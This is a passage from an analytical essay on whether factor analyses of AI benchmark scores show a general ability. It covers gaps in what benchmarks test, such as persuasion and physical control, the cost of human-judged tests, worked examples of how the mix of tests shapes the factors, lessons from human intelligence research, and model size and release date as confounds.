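Wang and colleagues left out single-step question sets, which supplied most of the scores in the early factor analyses. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six of these sets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, to find out whether public benchmarks could show that a model complies with the EU AI Act. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that bear on large-scale risks. Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of the 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies it tested.

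The counts for the skills most often missing from factor analyses are very low.

| Capability | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.33% | Big Bench Hard (300) |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | 0.44% | Big Bench Hard (574) |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.14% | BBQ (245) |

Even these counts are probably too high. BBQ tests for social bias by checking whether a model falls back on stereotypes when answering questions about people in ambiguous situations. Its 245 questions don't require a model to control anything, so they look like labelling errors, and without them only 32 questions remain. Prandi and colleagues identify a similar problem with the 9,502 questions labelled as testing multiple types of input, such as images or sound. Most come from MMLU and only describe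 a diagram or other visual material in words. The 642 questions on manipulation are also written questions, so the model has nobody to persuade.

Prandi and colleagues checked the model's labels against 597 expert-annotated questions. For capabilities, 78% of the model's labels were correct, and it found 76% of the labels the experts had assigned. That is reasonable overall, but it is weak evidence about rare categories. Given how they drew the sample, one would expect it to contain about two questions labelled as manipulation, six as long-horizon planning and one as physical control.

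The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions and BBQ another 30%, so the overall shares mostly reflect those two. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety. They found no questions on automated AI research, but coding benchmarks are where one would expect to find them. They argue that lenient labelling makes their estimates of the gaps conservative. This argument is convincing for persuasion and physical control, which the excluded benchmarks would hardly have covered either, but not for AI research.

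*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), a smaller audit of how benchmarks score an agent's behaviour, rated 15 agent benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of six aspects. Nine benchmarks got the top rating for tool use, but only two did for control decisions (such as whether to act, ask, refuse or stop), one for memory and the tracking of changing conditions, and none for efficiency. The ratings are the judgments of two researchers rather than of several independent annotators. The low score for memory still matters because long projects depend on memory.

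### What it takes to make a test practical

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check. They infer this from the pattern of coverage, which could have other causes. For example, developers may concentrate on programming because, as Wang and colleagues point out, software can speed up work in many other fields. None of the three audits tracks which proposed tests researchers abandon, but one can work out how the usual constraints would affect a particular test.

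Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the recipe for classic reasoning benchmarks: the tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can do the work within several hours and still do it better than AI. The article calls this recipe obsolete because models have become too good at such tests. It recommends dropping at least one of these features and warns that the resulting benchmarks take more time and money to build.

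Grading is the first difficulty in testing whether a model can change a sceptic's mind. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a persuasion test requires measuring what someone believed before and after the conversation, and preferably again some weeks later. A researcher could automate the test by having a language model rate how persuasive the argument looks, but an argument that a language model rates highly may not persuade a real sceptic.

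The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how far automatic grading now reaches. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines nine tests into the index. The weights below come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026. The latest version is 5.0.2, according to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the company's page about one of the nine tests.

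| Test | What the model does | Weight | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office tasks from four simulated projects | 15% | Language models |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Software |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long professional documents | 5% | Language models |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | Software and a language model |
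| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 technical tasks on a command line | 10% | Software |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific tasks on a command line | 15% | Software |
| CritPt v2 | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Software |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Language models |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 difficult academic questions | 10% | Language models |

No person grades any of these tests as part of a normal run. Language models can now grade work that has no single right answer. In AA-Briefcase, for example, they compare two models' reports and pick which has the better analysis and which is presented more professionally. This only helps with work that a judge can assess from the finished document, which excludes negotiations and sales pitches because their success depends on how the other party responds.

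Requiring text affects some skills more than others. A persuasion test can run as a typed conversation, but this leaves out voice and facial expression. A test of handling objects needs a robot or a simulator. Artificial Analysis describes its index as "primarily text-based" and in English. Models that accept images receive them in some of the tests, including for 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measures speech and visual reasoning separately. It has also begun testing whether language models can control robots, and presents this work as research previews outside the index.

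Adding images is probably the cheapest way to depart from the recipe. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's researchers laid out and numbered the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. They gave AI models the instruction manual and asked which step each part first appeared in. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed to manage the task in well under half an hour. One person can build a test like this in about a week. Cost is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of images in many older batteries than for the lack of robots.

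The length of a task is harder to preserve. A lobbyist might work on a politician for a year, but a benchmark would reduce this to one conversation. AA-Briefcase goes further than most tests, with projects that simulate several weeks of office work and a limit of 500 turns per task. However, the model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its own earlier work. In later weeks, it may instead receive the same files as every other model. This makes the results easier to compare, since an early mistake doesn't affect later tasks. It also removes much of what makes a long project difficult, including having to deal with the effects of earlier mistakes.

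None of the nine tests involves an opponent or a live human participant. In AA-Briefcase, the model can't ask the user a question. An earlier version of the index came closer with τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer support test in which another language model played the customer. A banking test from the same family replaced it in June 2026, and in September Artificial Analysis replaced that test with AutomationBench-AA. It cited the new test's broader range of workflows and private test set, not cost. The new test includes support work, but the model does it by operating software.

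### What human participants would cost

Even automatic tests are no longer cheap to run, and the most capable models are often the most expensive to test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per index task of $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1, which tied for first place. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $0.18 per task. At Fable's rate, running 1,000 tasks on one model at one setting would cost $7,630.

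Human participants add a cost that grows roughly in proportion to the number of models tested. An answer key can be reused for any number of models, but a persuasion test needs new people for each one, because someone whose mind has already changed is no longer a sceptic. For example, a hypothetical test with 300 participants per model at $10 each would cost $3,000 for one model and $300,000 for 100.

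A large AI developer could easily afford to run a costly test, but it has most reason to test its own models and perhaps a few competitors' models. A factor analysis needs results from the same test on dozens of models from many developers. Independent organisations that test this many models have to pay for each one. A skill may therefore be missing from every score matrix even if several careful studies have measured it.

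Epoch AI suggests reducing the cost of human judgment by using competitions where people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI proposes something similar for law reviews, conference papers and short-story contests. This could work well for testing a few leading models. It would be much less practical for a factor analysis, which needs many models, because law review editors are unlikely to read mostly mediocre submissions from 100 models.

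### The shift towards agent and office work

The standard recipe describes older benchmarks better than current ones. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three sets of short problems (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025) from its index and added GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the next update, in June, as a "broader shift toward agentic workloads". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had nearly mastered it.

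In version 5.0.1, five of the nine tests require a model to complete a task over many steps with tools, and they carry 60% of the weight. These tests differ greatly from the question sets in most published factor analyses, so a factor analysis of the current tests could find a different structure. Criticism of benchmarks as a set of multiple-choice exams is now out of date.

However, the change has mostly been towards longer technical work. Software changes and command-line tasks account for 40 of those 60 percentage points, and office work accounts for the other 20. Artificial Analysis also removed GDPval-AA from the index in October, although GDPval involved more skills than any other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' audit. It still runs the test separately, along with a legal test of 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Professional work is therefore better covered than the audit's 0.3%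 for law suggests, but an analyst who uses only the index's nine tests would miss some of it.

### From a leaderboard to a score matrix

Even a good test that someone has run on several models may be left out of a factor analysis, because the analysis needs scores from many models that also have scores on the other tests. Burnell and colleagues and Epoch AI both left out tests that didn't meet this requirement.

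Frequent benchmark updates make it harder to get scores for many models on the same tests. The testing company Vals AI has archived its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, where the old scores remain available, and no longer runs that benchmark on new models now that version 4.0 has replaced it. Artificial Analysis added three tests to its index in January 2026. By the end of October, it had removed one, and the other two had changed. An analyst can treat two versions as the same test, which may be wrong, or as separate tests with few models in common. Testers can avoid the problem by scoring older models on the new version, as Artificial Analysis did when it regraded all models on CritPt v2, but this becomes more expensive as tasks get longer.

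Scores on agent tests also depend partly on the software that connects the model to its tools. Wang and colleagues found only a few benchmarks, mostly for coding, on which they could compare models fairly, because different benchmarks often used different models and different agent software. Mazaheri and Mazaheri add that public leaderboards mix scores from different numbers of attempts and different rules about tools. The scores therefore reflect differences in set-up as well as in the models, which can weaken a test's correlation with other tests and make the skill it measures look more separate than it is.

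The format of the score is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI's index excludes Elo-style ratings, but Artificial Analysis converts the AA-Briefcase rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the leading rating of 1,811 becomes 0.66. Ratings from games or debates could be converted the same way if enough models had taken part.

A factor analysis can also use a test only if models score differently on it. Epoch AI recommends using unsolved mathematical problems to keep testing models that surpass human experts, but if no model in the matrix has solved any of them, the test's column has no variance and drops out. The same would happen to a robotics test that every language model failed.

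Zhu's data, with 96 configurations that had all 12 scores, show how these requirements work against a costly test. Suppose someone added a persuasion test with human participants and could afford to run it on only ten of those configurations. To keep a complete table, the analyst would have to drop either the persuasion test or the other 86 configurations, and ten rows are far too few for a factor analysis of 13 tests. Otherwise, the analyst would have to estimate the 86 missing scores from the other 12 tests. The persuasion test would then stay in the battery, but nearly nine-tenths of its scores would be predictions based on the assumption that persuasion correlates with what the other tests measure.

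## How the mix of tests changes the factors

Even if a persuasion test stays in a battery of twelve, it has little influence on the result, because it contributes one twelfth of the variance and the first component mostly reflects the other eleven tests. A made-up example shows exactly how much the mix of tests matters.

### An invented example with two kinds of test

Suppose there are two kinds of test, written problems and live negotiations. Across models, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and two tests of different kinds correlate at 0.1. These numbers are invented. Each analysis covers the same models and uses 12 tests, of which p are written problems and q are negotiations.

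Only two of the correlation table's 12 eigenvalues depend on how the two kinds of test relate. Tests of the same kind are interchangeable, so the weighted sums that correspond to these two eigenvalues give equal weight to all tests of the same kind. Only the total weight on each kind remains to be found, which reduces the problem to a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Written problems | Negotiations |
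|---|---|---|
| Written problems | 1 + 0.7(p − 1) | 0.1√(pq) |
| Negotiations | 0.1√(pq) | 1 + 0.7(q − 1) |

Call the diagonal entries a and d and the off-diagonal entry b. The two eigenvalues are

λ = (a + d)/2 ± √[((a − d)/2)² + b²]

With 11 written tests and one negotiation test, a is 8, d is 1 and b is about 0.33. Two eigenvalues are 4.5 ± 3.52, or 8.02 and 0.98. The other ten are 0.3 each, as in the three-test example. The first component captures 8.02/12, or 66.8%, of the variance.

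| Written + negotiation tests | First component's share | Second eigenvalue | Written test's loading on first component | Negotiation test's loading on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 0 | 72.5% | 0.30 | 0.85 | – |
| 11 + 1 | 66.8% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 2 | 61.1% | 1.66 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6 + 6 | 42.5% | 3.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The models and the relationship between the two skills are the same in every row, so the fall in the headline figure from 72.5% to 42.5% comes only from the choice of tests.

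The second row most resembles a typical benchmark battery with one unusual test. The second component's eigenvalue is 0.98, just below 1, so Kaiser's rule discards it and the analyst reports a single dimension. The output still shows the negotiation test's loading of 0.13, but the analyst could easily dismiss the test as a poor one.

Checking the model's fit wouldn't help either, because a common factor model with one factor fits the second row perfectly. If the written tests have loadings of 0.84 and the negotiation test has a loading of 0.12, the products of the loadings reproduce every correlation in the table. The model assigns nearly 99% of the negotiation test's variance to uniqueness, which doesn't separate a real skill from random noise.

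Adding a second negotiation test changes this. The one-factor model cannot explain why two tests that barely correlate with anything else correlate with each other at 0.7. The second eigenvalue rises to 1.66, so Kaiser's rule keeps a second factor. Parallel analysis might also keep it, but only narrowly, since the threshold in Zhu's data (96 models and 12 tests) was 1.57. Two tests are still weak evidence for a factor. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) gives three tests per factor as the bare minimum for a hierarchical model and cites advice to use at least four.

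The last row can mislead in a different way. All 12 tests load on the first component at 0.65, so it looks like a general factor, although the two skills are almost unrelated. The second component shows the split, because it captures another 32.5% of the variance and contrasts written tests with negotiations. Epoch AI's first component captured about half the variance, but its second was borderline, so its data don't look like two equal and nearly separate blocks of tests. The data could still contain a block of only one test.

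A reader who sees that the first component captures "about 70%" of the variance can't tell whether the lone test measures the same skill as the others or something entirely separate. In the 11 + 1 battery, the first component captures 66.7% when the correlation between the two kinds of test is zero, 68.7% when it is 0.4, and 72.5% when it is 0.7, where negotiation is no different from any other test.

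In an online text on intelligence testing, van der Ven gives an example from eyesight. Versions of an eye chart with letters, digits or figures yield a single factor, the focal distance of the lens. If we add a version in which only the colours differ, the charts no longer yield a single factor.

Some real benchmarks are only weakly correlated. Krakauer finds a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. That may be due to chance, because the comparison required only five models in common per pair. Krakauer also analyzes a smaller battery of five tests, which includes HumanEval but not MMLU-Pro. The first component explains 90% of the variance in that battery, but adding a sixth test might lower the figure.

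### What the tested skills imply about an untested one

Now suppose that the battery has no negotiation test at all. How much do the existing correlations reveal about how one would behave?

Let R be the table of correlations among the existing tests and c the list of the new test's correlations with each of them. The only mathematical restriction on c is

cᵀR⁻¹c ≤ 1

The left-hand side is the share of the new test's variance that the best weighted sum of the old tests could predict. The condition therefore only requires this share to be at most 100%, which is true of any test.

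Tests A, B and C from earlier all correlate with each other at 0.7. If a fourth test has the same correlation, c, with each of them, the condition becomes 3c²/2.4 ≤ 1, so c can be anything from −0.89 to 0.89. At 0.89, the fourth test correlates perfectly with the first component, and at −0.89 it correlates at −1, which means the models that do best on A, B and C do worst on it. The loading of an untested skill on the existing component could therefore be anything from −1 to 1, and testing more models on A, B and C would not narrow that range.

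Knowing one of the new correlations may not narrow down the others much. If the fourth test correlates with A at 0.7, and A correlates with B at 0.7, the fourth test could still correlate with B at anything from −0.02 to 1. A negative loading is plausible even for two useful skills, because what helps with one task can hurt another. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning went with better reasoning and worse text prediction.

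Anyone who extrapolates from a set of tests to an untested skill is adding an assumption, which may be a good one but needs its own support. The cleanest support would be random selection of tests. If the tests were drawn at random from all the tasks that matter, the tasks left out would resemble the ones included, just as the people a pollster misses resemble the people in a random sample. Benchmarks aren't a random draw, because which ones exist depends on how much they cost and how easy they are to grade.

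An analysis of what a new task requires might also justify extrapolating to it. The ADeLe Team rates how heavily each question draws on 18 abilities, such as attention and comprehension, and uses these ratings to predict which questions a model will get right. The predictions are scored by the chance that the method ranks a question the model answered correctly above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the score is 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unseen tasks. For the smallest Llama model among the 15 models tested, it is 0.73 on unseen tasks. This is decent evidence for extrapolating from some language tasks to others. It would support a prediction about negotiation only if the 18 abilities include those that negotiation requires.

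The most convincing support would be a record of successful predictions about whole categories of test. An analyst would leave out every test of one kind, predict the models' scores on those tests from the remaining kinds, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. Ruan and colleagues did something close to this with agent tasks, but the tests they predicted from already included programming, the ability that mattered most for those tasks.

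### When a weak correlation is only noise

Coverage bias can make separate skills look like one, but noisy tests can make one skill look like several. Every score includes some luck, such as which questions came up or which people took part. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that would persist if the whole test were repeated under the same conditions. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another, so it dilutes the correlation between them. This effect is called attenuation:

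observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose skill at negotiation and skill at written problems correlate at 0.8. The written test has a reliability of 0.9, but the negotiation test uses few participants and has a reliability of only 0.2. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.34. An analyst who ignored reliability would mistake two closely related skills for loosely related ones.

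The costly tests that batteries lack are also likely to be noisy, since researchers save money by using fewer participants or trials. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, a test must be 16 times as long to raise its reliability from 0.2 to 0.8. If the hypothetical persuasion test with 300 participants per model had a reliability of 0.2, reaching 0.8 would take 4,800 participants per model, at a cost of $48,000 instead of $3,000.

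Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula corrects for attenuation and turns 0.34 back into 0.8. But the correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If the negotiation test's reliability were really 0.4, the same observed correlation would imply a true one of 0.57. Researchers have been tempted to over-correct since factor analysis began. *g and Cognitive Elements of Information Processing* (Deary, 2002) reports that in 1904 Spearman found only small to medium correlations between mental ability and sensory discrimination (telling similar sensations apart), but speculated that the true correlation was close to 1 once he allowed for unreliability.

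A low loading for a new kind of test isn't enough to establish a separate skill, because noise in the test can also lower its loading. A good study would repeat the test on the same models and report its reliability, or use several tests of the new skill. If those tests correlate strongly with one another and weakly with everything else, noise can't explain the low loadings.

### The objection from human intelligence testing

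Psychologists have heard similar complaints about the choice of tests for a century, and many think the evidence has answered them. Spearman (1927) held in *The Abilities of Man* that the particular tests hardly matter for measuring g, a principle called the indifference of the indicator. Skepticality's *Spearman* explains that this is because all tests of cognitive ability correlate highly with one another. If the same were true of AI, a battery of written problems would work as well as any other battery.

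John Horn, a psychologist and persistent critic of the general factor (g), called it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities whose nature depends on which tests are in the battery. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested this claim in *Just one g* (2004), using data from 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart and the twins' spouses and relatives. Over about a week, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries developed by different groups of psychologists. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and patterns. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was more balanced and mostly used free-response rather than multiple-choice questions.

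For each battery, Johnson and colleagues grouped the tests into three to five narrower factors and then extracted a general factor from those. The three general factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one general factor for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as a model with a separate one for each. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each battery has its own arbitrary general factor.

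Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age. The five batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The general factors from four of the batteries all correlated with one another at 0.95 or more.

The fifth battery was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks with visual patterns. Its general factor correlated with the others at 0.85 on average and at as little as 0.77, which means that the two factors share only 59% of their variance. The battery was both short and narrow, so it is hard to tell which lowered the correlations. In the passage that Major quotes, the 2008 paper partly blames narrowness and suggests that a good measure of g probably needs both verbal and figural content. *The dependability of general-factor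 loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) emphasises the small number of tests. Of the five batteries, the Cattell most resembles a narrow set of benchmarks, and its general factor agreed least with the rest.

### Why broad batteries agree

Thomson's sampling theory, which explains test scores by many small independent abilities he called "bonds", predicts that broad batteries will agree closely even if there is no single general ability. As *A Gaggle of g's* notes, Thomson accepted factor analysis as a way to describe scores and doubted only the causal claims based on it.

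Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test draws on 700 of them at random, so any two tests again correlate at about 0.7. The total scores of two batteries of 12 such tests, with no test in common, would correlate at about 0.97, because almost every bond contributes to several tests in each battery.

This calculation assumes that every bond can contribute to any test. *A Gaggle of g's* observes that Thomson made the same assumption, and that each bond is therefore already a piece of general ability. If the assumption holds, a new test would also correlate with the old ones. It fails if negotiation depends on bonds that none of the written tests use, but the 0.97 would be the same in both cases.

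Agreement between general factors is also little help in predicting how strongly any one test will load. In the 2004 data, a test of family relationships in a pedigree chart loaded on g at 0.85, while a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots loaded at 0.31. The general factor explains 72% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second. To answer a question such as "Will a model that is good at mathematics be good at persuasion?", we need to know the loading of persuasion, which we can't get from the near-perfect correlations between the batteries' general factors.

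An experiment from 1987 suggests that the other tests in a battery affect a test's loading, but not greatly. Robert Thorndike inserted 17 tests one at a time into six separate batteries of eight tests, all from a set for military aircrew. Floyd and colleagues give a median correlation of 0.85 between the loadings from different batteries, with a range from 0.52 to 0.94.

Floyd and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,409 young adults. They inserted seven tests into batteries of eight, four or two other tests and calculated their loadings on g each time. By one common method, the loading of a concept formation test stayed between 0.69 and 0.73 in all five separate eight-test batteries. Visual matching, which involves picking out matching symbols quickly, loaded at 0.70 in a battery with several other timed tests, such as reading fluency and decision speed, but at 0.45 in a battery that was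 mostly about knowledge and language. Although the same people took the test, g explained half of its variance in the first analysis and a fifth in the second.

Floyd and colleagues nevertheless conclude that loadings are highly dependable under good conditions, with a coefficient of up to 0.99. That coefficient is for a loading averaged over 30 overlapping batteries, several battery sizes and two methods. In the same analysis, differences between the inserted tests account for 71% of the variation in single loadings, and most of the rest depends on the battery. An AI study usually has one battery, so 71% is the more relevant figure, and even that comes from batteries drawn at random from a well-designed set of tests.

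Major repeated the experiment with the data from the twin study and noticed a coverage problem in the earlier one, where 43% of the tests that Floyd and colleagues used to form batteries measured verbal knowledge or reading and writing. So the verbal comprehension test had the highest loadings, some of them 1 or higher, as if verbal comprehension and g were the same thing. When one kind of test dominates a battery, the "general" factor more heavily reflects what that kind of test measures. John Carroll, who reanalyzed more than 460 sets of human test data, described the general factor as "colored" or "flavored" by its ingredients.

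Major also checked how well small batteries recover g by comparing their first components with a general factor from a detailed model of all 42 tests. For random batteries of nine tests (eight plus the inserted one), the correlation averaged 0.93 and never exceeded 0.95. The average was 0.89 with five tests and 0.81 with three. These correlations are still high, but the tests came from the same 42 that defined the general factor, which makes agreement easier. In the later journal article of the same name, Major, Johnson and Bouchard (2011) argue that a small model with only one factor is a poor representation of g. Several AI analyses use such models, with five tests in Krakauer's main battery and eight in Ruan and colleagues'.

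### The edges of human intelligence

The claim that any battery of tests will do has always been limited to mental tests. Jensen (1994), a leading defender of g, defines a mental ability as one in which sensory acuity and motor strength or dexterity account for an insignificant part of the differences between people. Under that definition, a test of pure manual skill isn't a mental test, so it can't count against g. This is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a strong language model could control a robot arm.

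Skills near the boundary correlate less strongly with g. *The correlation of g with attentional and perceptual-motor ability tests* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2002) studied 584 applicants for jobs at Dutch Railways and bus companies. Their g scores correlated with the attention and perceptual-motor measures at between 0.14 and 0.56, with an average of 0.39, which means g accounts for about 15% of the variance in a typical measure. Noise probably lowers these correlations somewhat, so the skills themselves may be more closely related to g. The correlations are all positive, which is evidence for some general ability, but 0.39 is much too low for a g score to replace a driving test.

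Even the twin study had gaps of this kind. To save time and avoid duplication, the researchers didn't give participants one battery's test of social perception or another's tests of aiming and drawing. Johnson and colleagues also dropped a test of aesthetic judgment from the analysis because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. None of the remaining 42 tests requires someone to recognise another person's emotions or influence their behaviour. The correlations of 0.99 and 1.00 therefore don't show how emotional abilities relate to g, and they would probably have been just as high whatever that relationship was.

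### Batteries that share the same gap

In the invented example, tests have a correlation of 0.7 with others of the same kind and 0.1 with tests of other kinds. If two teams each build a battery of 12 tests, with no test in common, and give both batteries to the same models, the correlation between the two batteries' first components depends on the mix of tests in each.

| First team's battery | Second team's battery | Correlation between first components |
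|---|---|---|
| 11 written, 1 negotiation | 11 written, 1 negotiation | 0.96 |
| 6 written, 6 negotiation | 6 written, 6 negotiation | 0.94 |
| 11 written, 1 negotiation | 6 written, 6 negotiation | 0.73 |
| 12 written | 12 negotiation | 0.14 |

The first two teams agree almost perfectly although both have nearly ignored negotiation. They even agree slightly better than the two teams with balanced batteries. Close agreement between batteries is therefore good evidence of a common factor only if the batteries have different gaps. (The 0.73 in the third row is close to the Cattell test's 0.77, but that is a coincidence of the invented numbers.)

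The human batteries partly meet this condition because different groups built them with different ideas of intelligence and tried to cover a wide range of abilities. The Dutch batteries emphasized perception and dexterity, while the American ones emphasized words and reasoning. AI batteries are much more alike. They often share benchmarks, and they all omit skills that are expensive to test or hard to grade. Ilić's correlation of 0.99 between random batteries drawn almost entirely from MMLU belongs in the first row of the table.

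Over a century, psychologists have given people hundreds of kinds of mental test and have kept finding positive correlations between the scores. This gives some reason to expect the next test to correlate positively with the others, even though the mathematics doesn't require it. The ADeLe Team points out that psychologists took decades to develop such a diverse set of tests, and that AI may need different kinds of test from people. It adds that the structure of human abilities is stable over time, while the population of AI models keeps changing.

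Skills that are correlated in people may not be correlated in language models. Someone who takes a written exam has also spent years talking, arguing and handling objects, and whatever makes them quick to learn from books may also have helped them learn from that experience. A language model can score highly on the exam without it. The correlation between mathematical and negotiation skill in people is therefore weak evidence about the correlation in models. Measuring that correlation would require giving several reliable negotiation tests to models that also have scores on the usual benchmarks.

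## Model size, release date and developer effort as rival explanations

The result of such a study would also depend on which models it included. A wide range of model sizes or release dates raises all the correlations between benchmark scores, so skills that are almost unrelated among models of similar strength can look closely related.

### How a wide range of models produces a dominant factor

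In the invented example, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, and a written test correlates with a negotiation test at 0.1. Suppose these figures hold among models of similar size, and that in a sample of many sizes, a model's size shifts its scores on all the tests by the same amount. If this doubles the variance of each test from 1 to 2, it also adds 1 to the covariance between every pair of tests. The correlation between two written tests becomes (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85, the correlation between a written test and a negotiation test becomes (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, and the first component's share of the total variance rises.

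| Battery | Models of similar size | Models of many sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 written | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| 6 written, 6 negotiation | 42.5% | 71.3% |

An analyst who finds a share of about 72% could have a narrow battery and similar models, or a balanced battery and very different models. To find out which, the analyst can vary the tests and the models separately. If the share falls when the same tests are run on more similar models, the range of models was inflating it. The old battery was too narrow if the share falls when new kinds of test are added for the same models.

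Adding a new kind of test can give false reassurance when the models vary widely in size. With 11 written tests and one negotiation test, the negotiation test's loading on the first component is 0.13 among models of similar size but 0.63 among models of many sizes. The higher loading is useful for choosing between a tiny model and a huge one, but it would mislead someone choosing between two of the largest.

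### Controlling for model size

Real skills don't all grow with size at the same rate. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) finds that size explains 81% of the variance in models' factual knowledge but only about half of the variance in their linguistic competence. Even if nothing else linked the two, size would make them correlate at √(0.81 × 0.5), or about 0.64.

Larger models also do better on at least one social task. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 models can track what a person wrongly believes. Scores were about eight percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning was a significant predictor.

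Kearns examined how much model size contributes to a dominant factor, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are all multiple-choice and include parsing logical formulas and spotting sarcasm. The mean rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each subtask that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%.

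One would expect a drop of this size. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two tests, and the tests correlate at r, the correlation that remains after controlling for size is (r − s)/(1 − s). In Kearns's data, s ranges from 0.12 to 0.52. With r at 0.64 and s at the midpoint of that range, 0.32, the remaining correlation is (0.64 − 0.32)/0.68, or 0.47. So size explains only some of the correlation between subtasks. Some of the remainder may also reflect scale, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much training they had.

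Kearns's factor models seem to show a much larger effect of model size. With raw scores, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred model rescales the scores and lets size influence every factor, and it produces three smaller factors instead. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, but rescaling alone gives almost the same result.

| Scores | Size term in the model | Largest shares of shared variance |
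|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Most of the change therefore came from the rescaling. It essentially converts a score B, on a test with guessing rate c, to log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], which stretches the differences between models that are barely better than guessing. On a task with two options, the gap between 52% and 54% becomes more than four times as wide as the gap between 80% and 82%. Most subtasks have 250 questions, so luck alone can easily produce a two-point gap. Rescaling has a good rationale, since scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. But the first two rows use the same models and tests, and neither includes a size term, so the choice of units can turn one dominant factor into three.

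The three factors are probably also correlated. Model size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance, which alone would produce correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The factors could share a higher-order general factor, as could the three that Burnell and colleagues found.

Kearns's prediction test is better evidence on whether the subtasks share anything besides size. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components from the other subtasks, and 1.16 using Kearns's factors. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but both predicted better than size alone on all 19 subtasks. Models of the same size therefore differ in ways that carry over from one subtask to another, which is hard to reconcile with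 the claim that the general factor is only a proxy for size. The test doesn't show whether those differences carry over to a negotiation, because every subtask is a set of multiple-choice questions from one benchmark.

Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of the same base model, which can also make scores rise and fall together. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model across more than 1,500 leaderboard models and finds three causally linked capabilities behind six benchmarks.

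Another option is to control for a measured ability. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, one factor explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models. The factor remains after the analysis removes the part that fluid reasoning predicts, and it changes little with a different mix of models. Creativity scores therefore probably measure something besides reasoning. Model size could still raise scores in all six domains for reasons other than better reasoning.

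### Controlling for release date

Krakauer removed the effect of time instead. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks in the main battery, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Subtracting a straight-line trend reduces the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still retains the component, so steady improvement over time explains only part of this factor.

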